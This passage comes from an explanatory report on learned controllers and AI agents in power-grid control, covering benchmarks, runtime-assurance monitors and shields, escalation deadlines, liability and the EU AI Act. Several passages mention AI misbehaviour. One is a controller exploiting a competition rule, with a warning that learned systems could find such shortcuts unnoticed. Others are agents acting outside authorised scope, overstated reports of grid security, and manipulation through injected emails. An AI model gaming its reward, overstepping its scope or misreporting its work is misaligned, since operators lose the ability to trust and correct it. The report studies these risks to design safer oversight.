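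An operator who reads 98% as the chance that the action is right could therefore trust the controller too much in a rare emergency.

### The grid-control competitions

Much of the research on learned grid controllers uses simulated grids from a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). The competitions took place every year from 2019 to 2023 (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026, *Learning to Run Power Networks*). A new edition in 2026 was named after the European project AI4REALNET.

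A controller has to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks. Every five minutes of simulated time, it receives the loading of each line and other measurements. It can disconnect or reconnect a line, regroup the connections inside a substation so that power takes other paths, or, in some editions, change the output of generators. The simulator then calculates the new flows. In the 2026 edition, a line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if its loading exceeds twice its limit. The scenario ends if the grid collapses.

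Many entrants train their controllers by reinforcement learning. The controller starts by acting more or less at random, and the training software gives it a numerical reward after each action. Over many scenarios, training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The researchers then score the controller on scenarios they left out of training.

Zetto and colleagues compared several methods on a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each scenario covered four weeks, or 8,064 steps.

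| Controller | Average share of steps survived |
|---|---|
| Takes no action | 10.5% |
| Learns to adjust generators | 20.7% |
| Learns to switch lines and regroup substations | 40.3% |
| Best earlier learned controller, with added rules | 91.8% |
| Looks ahead through possible actions | 92.8% |
| Looks ahead, with a reward only for survival | 98.4% |

The last two controllers use a method adapted from AlphaZero, a board-game program that explores sequences of moves before choosing one. Zetto and colleagues consider the small grid effectively solved but conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough. Their standard controller also follows a fixed rule and intervenes only when a line's loading passes 98%.

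A survival rate of 98.4% would still be poor for a real grid. If the failed scenarios ended halfway through on average, about one four-week scenario in 32 would end in a collapse. The scenarios are deliberately hard, as the result for taking no action shows, so this rate does not predict how often the grid would collapse in normal operation. But the figures are averages of the best moment in each training run, so they somewhat overstate how well the controllers would perform in regular use.

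The 2026 competition used a larger grid with 186 lines and a simulated attacker that disconnected some of them without warning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries. The entry completed 189 of the 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took about ten seconds.

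This successful controller uses approximate calculations to find promising actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each and chooses the one with the best predicted result. It has no learned decision rule, and when Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned parts, they detected no benefit. One part was meant to predict whether the grid would survive for several hours after a line outage. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the models they tested ranked the right one higher only 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers caution that these results apply only to the models they tried.

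### How far the simulation is from a control room

The entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues also exploited a rule of the competition. The simulated attacker could not start an attack in a region if one of its permitted target lines there was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever loading was low enough. Across 764 practice scenarios, this trick reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706.

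On a real grid, having a line already disconnected would not protect a region from a storm, and it would leave less spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed the trick deliberately and explain it openly. A learning system rewarded for completing scenarios might find a similar shortcut without its designers noticing, and its score would then make it look safer than it was.

The five-minute steps are too long to capture the fastest emergencies. The final 90 seconds of the Iberian blackout would fit within a single step, as would the few seconds in which frequency falls after a power station fails. The competitions therefore test what operators do over minutes and hours, such as relieving overloads, and not what relays do. The entry also received a forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour. It did not face alarms that had stopped working, as operators did in Ohio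 in 2003, or a telephone call from a neighbouring grid.

Most of this research also has a single controller run the whole grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) points out that control of real grids is often decentralised, and offers a benchmark in which several controllers act at the same time. Controllers that each work well alone may still interact badly.

### RAND's model of AI spreading across a grid

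The RAND study *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) examined such interactions between companies by adapting an existing mathematical model of a power market. In the model, some companies generate power and others, called load aggregators, buy it for groups of customers. Each company tries to increase its own payoff, but all of them lose if supply and demand do not match. The payoffs together measure the welfare of the whole system.

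In each round, the model picks one company at random to change how much power it generates or buys, though communication failures sometimes prevent the change. The company chooses among its options using a formula that turns their payoffs into probabilities, much as a controller's scores are turned into probabilities. It usually makes a good choice but occasionally a bad one.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI by giving some companies an advantage. In the most important version, these companies could consider every level of generation or demand, while the others could consider only levels close to their current one. The researchers varied the number of companies with AI from one to twelve on each side of the market, and ran each set-up 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

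Welfare rose and stayed high when few companies had AI, though the rise could be slow. It rose faster when more companies had AI, but more runs later fell into a much worse state and did not recover. The paper is inconsistent about whether the most stable fast result came with three or six AI-equipped companies on each side.

The range of options matters because it limits how large a mistake can be. Suppose a generator producing 100 MW makes a bad choice. The others can easily compensate if it can change its output by only 10 MW, but if it can jump to 500 MW, the next company to move may be unable to offset the extra 400 MW, or may make its own mistake. Welfare fell in this way only when there were many AI-equipped companies, their options were unrestricted, and they sometimes chose badly.

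When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI-equipped companies to nearby options as well, the runs settled in a stable state. Welfare was much better than in the bad state but worse than with a few unrestricted AI-equipped companies. The other three advantages (faster decisions, more reliable communication and a higher chance of picking the best option) did not cause the decline.

The result therefore depends on how the model represents AI. Tapia and colleagues tested each advantage separately, but a real AI system might both consider more options and make fewer mistakes, and making fewer mistakes could offset the effect of considering more options. When they reproduced the original model, in which every company could consider all options but none had AI, it also drifted into the bad state. This suggests that large, uncoordinated changes cause the problem, whoever makes them.

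Tapia and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their exploratory working paper. They could not fully reproduce the original model's results. Their version has no overloaded lines or cascades, so its "welfare" measure does not directly measure blackouts. The simulations offer some support for limiting how far an AI system can move in one step. The paper also recommends human oversight or keeping AI in less critical roles, but the simulations did not include a person who approved or refused decisions, so they provide no evidence for or against asking an operator.

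### Tests of AI agents on grid tasks

An agent built on a language model repeatedly reads the state of a system, works out a step, carries it out with a tool and reads the result. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors can build up as this cycle repeats and that some actions are irreversible. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time if one wrong step spoils the result.

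Agents do well on some well-defined analysis tasks. *PowerDAG* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about local distribution grids. The system gives its language model examples of similar tasks and checks that each tool has what it needs before it runs. On the first attempt, the best model got three of 150 questions wrong (98% accuracy), and a smaller model that a utility could run on its own computers got 11 wrong (92.67%). The smaller model's result is more relevant if control rooms have to avoid cloud services.

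Correcting problems on a grid is harder. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports on GridDebugAgent, which tries to remove all violations, such as overloads, after an outage. It succeeded in 17 of 39 simulated cases (43.6%), and its success rate fell with grid size, as the table shows.

| Connection points in the test grid | Cases repaired completely | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|
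| 14 | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| 30 | 46.2% | 69.2% |
| 57 | 23.1% | 53.8% |

The average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest grid to 42.5 on the largest, where the agent often reached the limit on how long it could continue. A higher limit might improve the result, but the agent would take longer in an emergency, and real transmission grids have thousands of connection points. Incomplete repairs still helped, and violations across all the cases fell from 497 to 237.

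The researchers judged success by recalculating the flows after the agent had finished, so an agent could not pass just by claiming to have fixed the problem. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) also checks agents' claims against engineering calculations that the agents cannot see. It examines, too, whether agents stop too early when searching for dangerous combinations of failures. An operator who receives a confident report that the grid is secure would want to know how many combinations the agent tested.

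Agents can also fail in more basic ways. *RestoreBench* (2026) tests whether language models can correct the inputs in 46 cases where a standard calculation of the grid's flows finds no solution. Agents generally did better than a plain chatbot, but setups with several cooperating agents took longer. In some failed attempts, the calculation still found no solution. In others, the model proposed an invalid action, produced output in the wrong format or ran out of time. Software can automatically reject invalid actions, but it is harder to catch valid ones that make the problem worse.

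These success rates depend on the language model and the software around it, and newer models may do better. The tests can also be faulty. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 types of engineering task, found that when every agent fails a task, the task itself may be defective. It also found that the cheaper and open models that companies tend to try first still make many errors, though it does not claim to measure competence on an industrial scale.

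Even an agent that is good at its task may not keep to it. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted outside their authorised scope, as OpenAI did in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Harder to predict and harder to check

These differences weaken one of the main arguments for automatic action, that others can plan around it. If learned controllers decided when generators in Texas disconnect, planners would have to rely on test results instead of the nine-minute limit at 59.4 Hz, and they would need new tests after each retraining.

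Even a small update can be hard to judge. In the 2026 competition, Krame Kadurha and colleagues used ten scenarios to compare two versions of their controller that differed only in which lines they kept disconnected. The new version scored 16.5 points higher in one phase and 4.2 points lower in the next. A company that updated its controller every season would need far more than ten scenarios to know whether each update was an improvement.

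People may also be able to manipulate an agent through what they write in the emails or outage reports it reads, which they cannot do with a fixed rule once it is in service. Al-Refai and colleagues count such manipulation among the disturbances that a trustworthy agent must withstand.

Escalation also becomes harder. When a relay proposes a cut, the operator can compare one frequency reading with one setting. The competition controller can combine switching in three regions with changes to several generators, usually in under a second. An operator would need much longer to judge whether the combination was sensible, and could not repeat the search herself.

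She could run a separate simulation of the proposed action and check the resulting flows. This is more useful than reading the agent's explanation, because Al-Refai and colleagues note that an explanation may only rationalise a decision after the fact. But if her simulation uses the same wrong line data as the controller, it will repeat the mistake. Running the simulation also takes time, so it suits an overload forecast for the afternoon better than one that will trip a line in two minutes.

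A learned controller may still be better than the available alternatives, particularly when an emergency is too fast for people and too complicated for a simple rule. Software that decides in under a second could have connected reactors in the 57 seconds before the first large disconnection in Spain in 2025. But no blackout in Europe had ever followed this pattern, so a controller trained on past events would have had no example to learn from unless someone had simulated one. An automatic voltage setting on the reactors would not have depended on training data.

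## How can hard override rules and escalation be combined?

A learned controller may find a better answer than any written rule, but engineers cannot tell from its settings what it will do next. A grid company can put fixed limits on such a controller and send some of its proposals to an operator. In the main designs, when the controller reaches a limit, either a simpler controller takes over, software blocks the action, or a person has to approve it.

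### A simple controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, a complex controller stays in charge only as long as a simple monitor lets it. The design repeats four steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, works out what state the command would lead to.
3. If that state is in a safe range, the command goes through unchanged.
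4. If not, a basic controller takes over, which engineers have also verified.

F-16 fighters carry such a system to keep them from hitting the ground. The pilot is the complex controller. The monitor keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up, and takes over when that path comes too close to the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

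The monitor has to act before the aircraft, or the grid, reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The safe range therefore contains only the states from which the basic controller can still prevent harm. For a car that brakes at a rate a and is a distance d from the wall,

highest safe speed = √(2 × a × d).

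A car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks only every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes once the car is within 35 metres of the wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the safe range by the furthest the system can move between two checks.

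The same reasoning applies to voltage. Suppose power stations disconnect at 435 kV, and a basic controller can keep voltage below that level by connecting reactors if it starts by 430 kV. If voltage can rise by 2 kV a second and the monitor checks it once a second, the controller must take over at 428 kV.

Engineers can calculate the safe range beforehand, or the monitor can simulate the basic controller's response from the current state, as on the F-16. A range calculated beforehand needs little computing during operation, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the calculation can become unmanageable for complicated systems. A simulation is easier to set up but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

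Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, calculated the range beforehand for a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage at the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The researchers derived a formula, called a barrier certificate, that is positive only where the basic controller can keep the voltage safe. The monitor switches to the basic controller if

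predicted value of the formula at the next step − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0.

It also switches if the voltage or another measured quantity might leave its normal operating range before the next step.

To test whether the monitor switched too early, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, when the limit was 494.4 volts, about 9 milliseconds before a violation would have occurred. In ordinary runs with only the solar panels connected, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the basic controller. The monitor never intervened in those runs, so the protection did not reduce performance. The researchers ran all of these tests in a simulator, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind the formula.

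A company can retrain the complex controller without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor does not depend on how the controller works. This removes part of the retesting needed after each update. Hobbs and colleagues still expect the controller's owner to have some confidence in it, since a poor controller would keep triggering switches to the basic one.

### Blocking single actions

A learned controller keeps choosing the actions, while a shield checks each one before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any that are unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield needs no knowledge of how the controller learned, but needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. For a grid, that model is usually a simulation of the power flows.

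Malik took the learned controller that had failed quickly after a line outage and added a shield to it. The shield simulated one step ahead and vetoed any action that would load a line too heavily. Another version also had a learned upper layer that chose from a short list of permitted switching actions. The table shows averages for episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Test grid and controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes |
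|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, no shield | 164.3 | 92% | – |
| Small grid, shield | 187.6 | 89% | not given |
| Small grid with outage, no shield | 50.4 | 121% | – |
| Small grid with outage, shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid with outage, upper layer and shield | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no shield | 200.0 | 88% | – |
| Large grid, shield | 200.0 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Large grid, upper layer and shield | 200.0 | 87% | 12.4 |

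The shield tripled survival after an outage but did not prevent overloads. On the large grid, where the unshielded controller already survived every episode, the shield vetoed many actions and peak loading rose slightly. These results need independent confirmation because Malik's preprint still contains drafting notes and gives two different descriptions of what replaces a vetoed action.

A shield can also stand between an AI agent and the grid's controls. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested one on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. The agent cannot operate equipment directly. Each command first goes to a simulation, which checks for overloaded lines, areas cut off from the grid, generators beyond their limits and excessive load shedding. Rafy used a random proposal generator instead of a real language model, and set it to make mostly unsafe proposals under attack. Of 500 proposals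 made under attack, 421 were unsafe. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 of them through, and the simulation check blocked them all.

That perfect score was guaranteed because Rafy used the check's own grid model to decide which proposals were unsafe. The check let through 5.63% of the unsafe actions when loads on the real grid differed from the model by up to 20%, and 30.09% when the lines could carry 20% less than in the model. The check also ignored voltage, so it could not have detected the danger in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

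For fast events, the filter has to be in the equipment itself. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) describes filters that adjust an inverter's power using only the frequency it measures and how fast that frequency is changing. In simulations of a 39-point grid, the filters contained frequency swings, but the frequency could still leave its limits if the filter responded too slowly or the inverter had no spare power. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) proposes a similar filter for the software that adjusts power stations every few seconds. This filter changes commands that would overload a line.

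Developers can also train a controller to avoid unsafe states. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a controller trained this way reduced voltage violations by roughly 70–90% compared with leaving the grid alone. This training makes violations rarer, whereas a shield is meant to prevent every violation that its model can predict. A company can use both, and the shield should then intervene less often.

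When developers add the shield also matters. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared controllers trained with a shield to controllers given one only after training, on tasks such as cruise control and regulating an electronic voltage converter. The controllers trained with a shield performed better, which may be because the others had learned a strategy that the shield kept interrupting.

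A shield may also block useful actions. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) reports that grid operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are considering such shields for new solar and battery plants. It is not yet well understood how much the shields would limit the help these plants can give when grid frequency falls.

### Bad limits and weak fallbacks

Rafy's test with wrong line ratings shows what happens when limits are too loose. If a line is rated at 1,000 MW in the model but can safely carry only 800 MW on a hot, windless day, the shield will permit a flow of 900 MW. Engineers could lower every rating in the model by 20%, but the shield would then block harmless actions on cool days.

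People tend to switch off a system whose limits are too tight. The designers of the F-16 system had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and concluded that the system should take over only in the last 1.5 seconds before a recovery would scrape the ground. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Pilots can also select smaller margins for low flying, in exchange for less protection. Control room operators might well switch off a shield that vetoes several sensible redispatches.

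The basic controller does not have to do everything the complex one can, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design. A fallback that only keeps voltage within limits is enough, even if the learned controller also saves money. But it must be able to do this from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. In one of Malik's descriptions, the shield replaces a vetoed action with no action. If an outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded, which could explain the peak loading of 114%.

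A fallback that suits one emergency can also make another worse, as load shedding probably did in Spain and Portugal.

Some fallbacks are themselves too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that software can instead check the fallback's commands at runtime. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s. Safety then depends entirely on the check being fast and accurate enough.

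Control may also switch back and forth. If the basic controller takes over at 428 kV and hands control back at 427.9 kV, a learned controller that always pushes the voltage up could regain control every few seconds. This causes wear on equipment with mechanical switches. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safety filters can chatter in a similar way.

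The usual remedy is a separate, stricter condition for handing back control. Damare and colleagues return control only if the formula's value would stay positive for several more steps at its current rate of change. A company could also require an operator to find out what went wrong first, though the grid would then run longer on the less capable controller.

### Small steps without asking

Under a pre-authorised range, a system can take small, reversible steps on its own but must refer anything larger to a person. For example, an agent might be allowed to change any one generator's output by up to 10 MW in one step, and the output of all generators together by up to 40 MW in an hour. Without the hourly total, it could move 200 MW in twenty permitted steps, much as MCAS on the 737 MAX kept adding small commands to lower the nose. Results from RAND's simulated power market gave some support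 for limiting the size of a single step.

"Reversible" needs a careful definition. An operator can undo a 10 MW reduction within minutes, but a power station that has shut down may take hours to restart. An operator can also reconnect a district after a needless cut, but its residents will already have lost an hour of heating.

Sharma and Pursiainen call this general approach bounded autonomy. They would give AI in critical infrastructure more freedom only where people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time, and would leave strategic decisions in an unexpected crisis to people. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that developers should search deliberately for the worst cases and make escalation and fallback rules part of the design. Each company still has to turn these principles into specific limits, in units such as megawatts and minutes.

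Such ranges are least helpful in an emergency. An agent allowed to move only 40 MW cannot relieve an overload that requires moving 200 MW, so it must ask for approval when time is short. Widening the range in emergencies would give the agent the most freedom in the conditions it has the least information about. The alternative is to decide beforehand what happens if the operator does not answer in time.

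### Proposals with a deadline

In negotiated escalation, the system sends the operator enough information to decide and accepts more than a yes or no. The message contains:

- the proposed action and its predicted effect,
- one or two alternatives, including doing nothing,
- the measurements behind the proposal, with an independent reading if there is one,
- the deadline, and
- the default on silence.

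The operator can approve or refuse the proposal, or send back a changed version. The software simulates the changed version against the same limits and shows her the result while she still has time to choose something else. A shield can also start this exchange. For example, when Rafy's check blocks a command, it lists the limits the command would have broken and refers the decision to an operator or a separately certified controller.

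An overloaded line often gives enough time for this. Simple Thread's *Understanding PJM Ratings*, a software company's guide to ratings on a large grid in the eastern United States, lists emergency ratings that apply for 15 minutes to four hours and another for extreme conditions that applies for up to 15 minutes. ISO-NE's *OP-19* (2025), a procedure for New England, likewise applies limits that go from a short-time emergency rating back to normal after a circuit is lost.

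Suppose a line has a normal rating of 1,000 MW and a 15-minute emergency rating of 1,150 MW. A neighbouring line fails, and the flow jumps to 1,100 MW. Moving 1 MW of generation from one end of the line to the other reduces the flow by 0.5 MW, so the operator has to move 200 MW to return to the normal rating. The generators can change their output by 50 MW a minute, so the redispatch takes four minutes and must start by minute 11. Engineers who want a minute to spare will set the default to start at minute 10.

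| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flow jumps to 1,100 MW |
| 1 | The software proposes moving 200 MW of generation and shows the alternatives |
| 1–8 | The operator can approve, refuse or change the proposal |
| 8 | The deadline passes; if she has not answered, the software alerts a second operator and repeats its simulation with new measurements |
| 10 | The pre-approved redispatch starts, unless an operator has refused it |
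| 14 | The flow is back at 1,000 MW |
| 15 | A relay opens the line if it is still overloaded |

At minute 4, the operator might remember that the power station due to raise its output has had trouble with a pump all day. She proposes a different station, where each extra megawatt of output reduces the flow by only 0.4 MW. That means moving 250 MW, which takes five minutes, so it must start by minute 9 to leave the same spare minute. The software confirms this, and she approves the change.

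If she refuses because she thinks the flow reading is wrong, nothing happens at minute 10. The relay measures the current itself, so it will leave the line in service if she is right. If she is wrong, it will open the line at minute 15 and the power will shift to other lines.

### What silence means

The company can change what kind of control this is without altering the message, the simulation or the relay.

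| At minute 10 | What the operator has | If nobody reads the message |
|---|---|---|
| The redispatch starts unless she has refused | A veto | It starts, as it would under a fixed rule with a ten-minute delay |
| The redispatch starts only if she has approved | The power to approve | The relay opens the line at minute 15 |
| The redispatch starts even if she has refused | Advance notice | It starts, as a hard override rule |

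Suppose the software sends 100 such proposals over several years, ten of them because of faulty readings, and the operators fail to answer 20. If faulty readings are equally common among the unanswered proposals, 18 of the 20 concern real overloads. If the software acts by default, it makes two needless redispatches, which cost some money. If it does nothing, the relays may disconnect up to 18 overloaded lines. Acting is clearly the better default for redispatch.

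If the action were cutting off a district, two needless cuts would do more harm, and the choice would depend on how likely each overload was to spread. The earlier comparison of expected losses assumed that nothing happens if the operator doesn't answer. If the system instead acts by default in time, a late answer no longer causes a missed action, but needless actions go ahead unless the operator stops them before then.

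When the software acts unless an operator objects, it is also easy for her to ignore its messages. After seeing it choose well fifty times, she may stop opening them, and her veto then has no practical effect. The company can measure this by requiring her to acknowledge each message separately from deciding on it. Its records will then show whether she was still considering the proposal at minute 8 or had never seen it. If many deadlines pass with the messages unread, the company should treat the arrangement as a fixed rule and test it as one.

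An intruder could exploit the same default by flooding the operator with messages so that a harmful action goes ahead without the operator reading the request. The default should therefore come from a short list of actions that engineers have approved in advance. If the operator does not reply, the software should never start an action merely because an agent has proposed it.

Several deadlines can also expire together. Suppose two lines are overloaded and each default relies on 200 MW from the same power station, which has only 250 MW to spare. Either redispatch would work alone, but they can't both go ahead in full. The software has to simulate the two together before minute 10. If no approved combination works, it has to alert the operator while she still has time to choose which line to relieve first.

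## Who is responsible, and what do laws and official guidance require?

Suppose a pre-approved redispatch starts at minute 10 because the operator has not answered, and the flow reading was wrong. Four parties could each reasonably blame another: the engineers who put the action on the approved list, the manager who decided that no answer would count as approval, the supplier who wrote the software, and the operator who left the message unread.

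With a hard override rule, the people who wrote and approved the rule make the decision in advance, and nobody on shift has anything to decide. If a remedial action scheme disconnects the wrong power station, investigators can ask the scheme's owner and the reliability coordinator that approved it for their reasons. With escalation, the decision falls to the operator on shift, who usually did not choose the software, the measurements or the deadline.

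### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human in an automated system can be blamed for a failure even if that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and its makers.

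One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where a light misled the operators about the valve, but some investigators still blamed them. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft.

An approval button can put an operator in the same position. If software sends her more proposals than she can check, she may approve some without reading them, and the log will still name her as the approver of every one.

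The log may also make her more likely to approve, because she can point to the software's recommendation if she approves a bad proposal but has to defend her decision alone if she refuses a good one. This would add to automation bias, though the effect is a plausible guess that has not been measured.

Elish works from a few famous accidents, so she cannot show how often people take the blame unfairly. The inquiries into large grid emergencies only partly fit her argument. The 2003 investigators did not blame the operators alone, and the Texas inquiry found that operators had applied their emergency measures correctly. An employer or a newspaper may settle on a culprit within days, without the months that investigators can spend tracing a decision back to its origins.

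Defenders of human approval reply that people can contest a decision when a named person approved it, because they can question that person in a way they can't question a neural network. A family that lost its heating for six hours can ask who chose its district and why. A regulator can question the operator, compare her reasons with the log and order better training.

The reply shows that someone should have to answer for the decision, but it does not show that this should be the operator on shift. The engineer who approved a relay setting can also give reasons, and hers are often better because she wrote them down before anything went wrong. The reply is stronger against learned controllers, because no engineer chose the point at which they act. A company could still name a manager to answer for the controller's test results, its limits and the decision to use it.

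Good records help assign responsibility correctly. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partners, recommends logging an AI system under an identity separate from those of users and other machines. Otherwise, if an AI agent opened a breaker through an operator's account, the log would show that the operator had done it.

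### Several companies behind one action

A control-room agent may run on one company's language model, inside a second company's software, on a third company's network. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this a many-hands problem in *Regulating AI Agents* and argue that AI agents widen the gaps between what each party knows. For example, the model's developer may know that an update made the model less reliable at following long instructions, and the grid company knows which breaker supplies a hospital, but neither has both pieces of information.

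American law has not settled who pays if such a system causes a failure. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), an article for companies that own power stations, lists three possible claims:

- product liability against the supplier, for a defective algorithm;
- negligence against the power station's owner, for inadequate oversight, testing or validation; and
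- strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, if AI controls safety-critical systems and a court considers the activity abnormally dangerous.

Ordinary insurance policies may exclude such losses. All three claims are against companies, so an operator is more likely to lose her job or reputation than to pay damages. The negligence claim gives a company a reason to keep an approval step that does little good, because the company can present the step to a court as oversight.

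### Choosing whom to disconnect

Responsibility matters most when the decision is about who loses power. In automatic load shedding, a company's engineers make that decision when they assign circuits to stages, although the process can look impartial because relays disconnect the customers. Unless the assignments change, the same customers lose power first every time. If frequency fell to 59.2 Hz four times and to 58.4 Hz once over ten years, customers in the first of Texas's new stages would lose power five times and those in the last stage once. Regularly moving circuits between stages would reduce this disparity, with each customer losing power 1.8 times on average. However, the company would have to change many relay settings, and wrong settings are already a leading cause of misoperations.

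There is no single fair way to choose which customers lose power. Suppose a company has to cut off one of two equally large districts at a time for six hours. In district A, 50 homes depend on electric medical equipment, and in district B, 200 do. Cutting off only A endangers the fewest people but puts the whole burden on that district. If the company alternates, each district loses power for three hours, but an average of 125 of these homes are without power over the six hours.

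A regulator that settles this in a public proceeding can hear both districts and has to publish its reasons. It can take months to decide, and people can challenge the rule before it harms them. But well-organised groups are more likely to take part and win exemptions. An operator who decides in the control room can consider conditions that night, such as district A having also lost power the day before. But nobody from either district has a say, and she has little time to check whether she is favouring places she knows.

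Public rules often leave part of the decision open. Texas, for instance, lets companies weigh gas facilities against hospitals and choose the circuits. Publishing the full list of circuits would help customers challenge it, but it would also help an attacker.

Optimisation software makes the choice of principle more urgent. Suppose an hour without power costs four times as much in a business district as in a poor suburb with equal demand. Software set to minimise the economic cost of an outage will cut off the suburb every time, and an operator who approves one cut at a time may not notice the pattern. A fixed limit could prevent this, such as a rule that no district may lose power for more than three hours above the average in a month. A regulator can debate such a limit in public without understanding the software.

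### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's binding rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act defines an AI system as one that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce its output. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act therefore covers a neural network that decides when to shed load, but not an ordinary frequency relay.

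An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act either because it is in a product already covered by certain EU product safety laws or because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include safety components in the management and operation of electricity, gas, heating and water supply.

"Safety component" is hard to apply to a grid because the Act's definition and its preamble describe the term differently. The definition includes a component whose failure would endanger people or property. The preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A learned load-shedding controller would fit both descriptions, while a demand forecast probably fits neither. A controller that redispatches generators all day could endanger people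 if it failed, but the grid may need it to function, so the definition covers it and the preamble arguably does not. The definition should carry more weight because the preamble is not binding.

A supplier can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human decision. Software that summarises maintenance requests might qualify.

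The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to Annex III systems, including those for electricity, gas and water. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

### Whether Article 14 requires approval

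Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
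- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. The same article does require approval when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Because the legislators included no such requirement for electricity, a human on the loop, who can override and stop the system, can satisfy Article 14.

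It is less clear how Article 14 applies to very fast actions. If a learned controller sheds load within half a second, the operator can switch it off beforehand and reconnect customers afterwards, but she cannot intervene while it acts. A regulator might accept this, because Article 14 ties oversight to the risks and the context, and waiting for the operator would defeat the purpose. It might also decide that nobody can effectively oversee an action that ends before anyone sees it. No court has decided the question, because the rules do not apply yet.

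The duty to provide a safe stop also requires more for a grid than for most machines. A factory robot can usually stop moving, but something must still control a grid's voltage after an operator switches off the learned controller. The company would therefore need a fallback, such as the basic controller used in runtime assurance.

Article 26 partly addresses Elish's concern by requiring an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company that punished an operator for using her stop button would have trouble showing that she had real authority.

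Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these rules suit AI agents. They think the Act's oversight duties fit poorly with systems designed to work largely without people. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after it enters service, which may not hold for an agent that adapts to its tasks.

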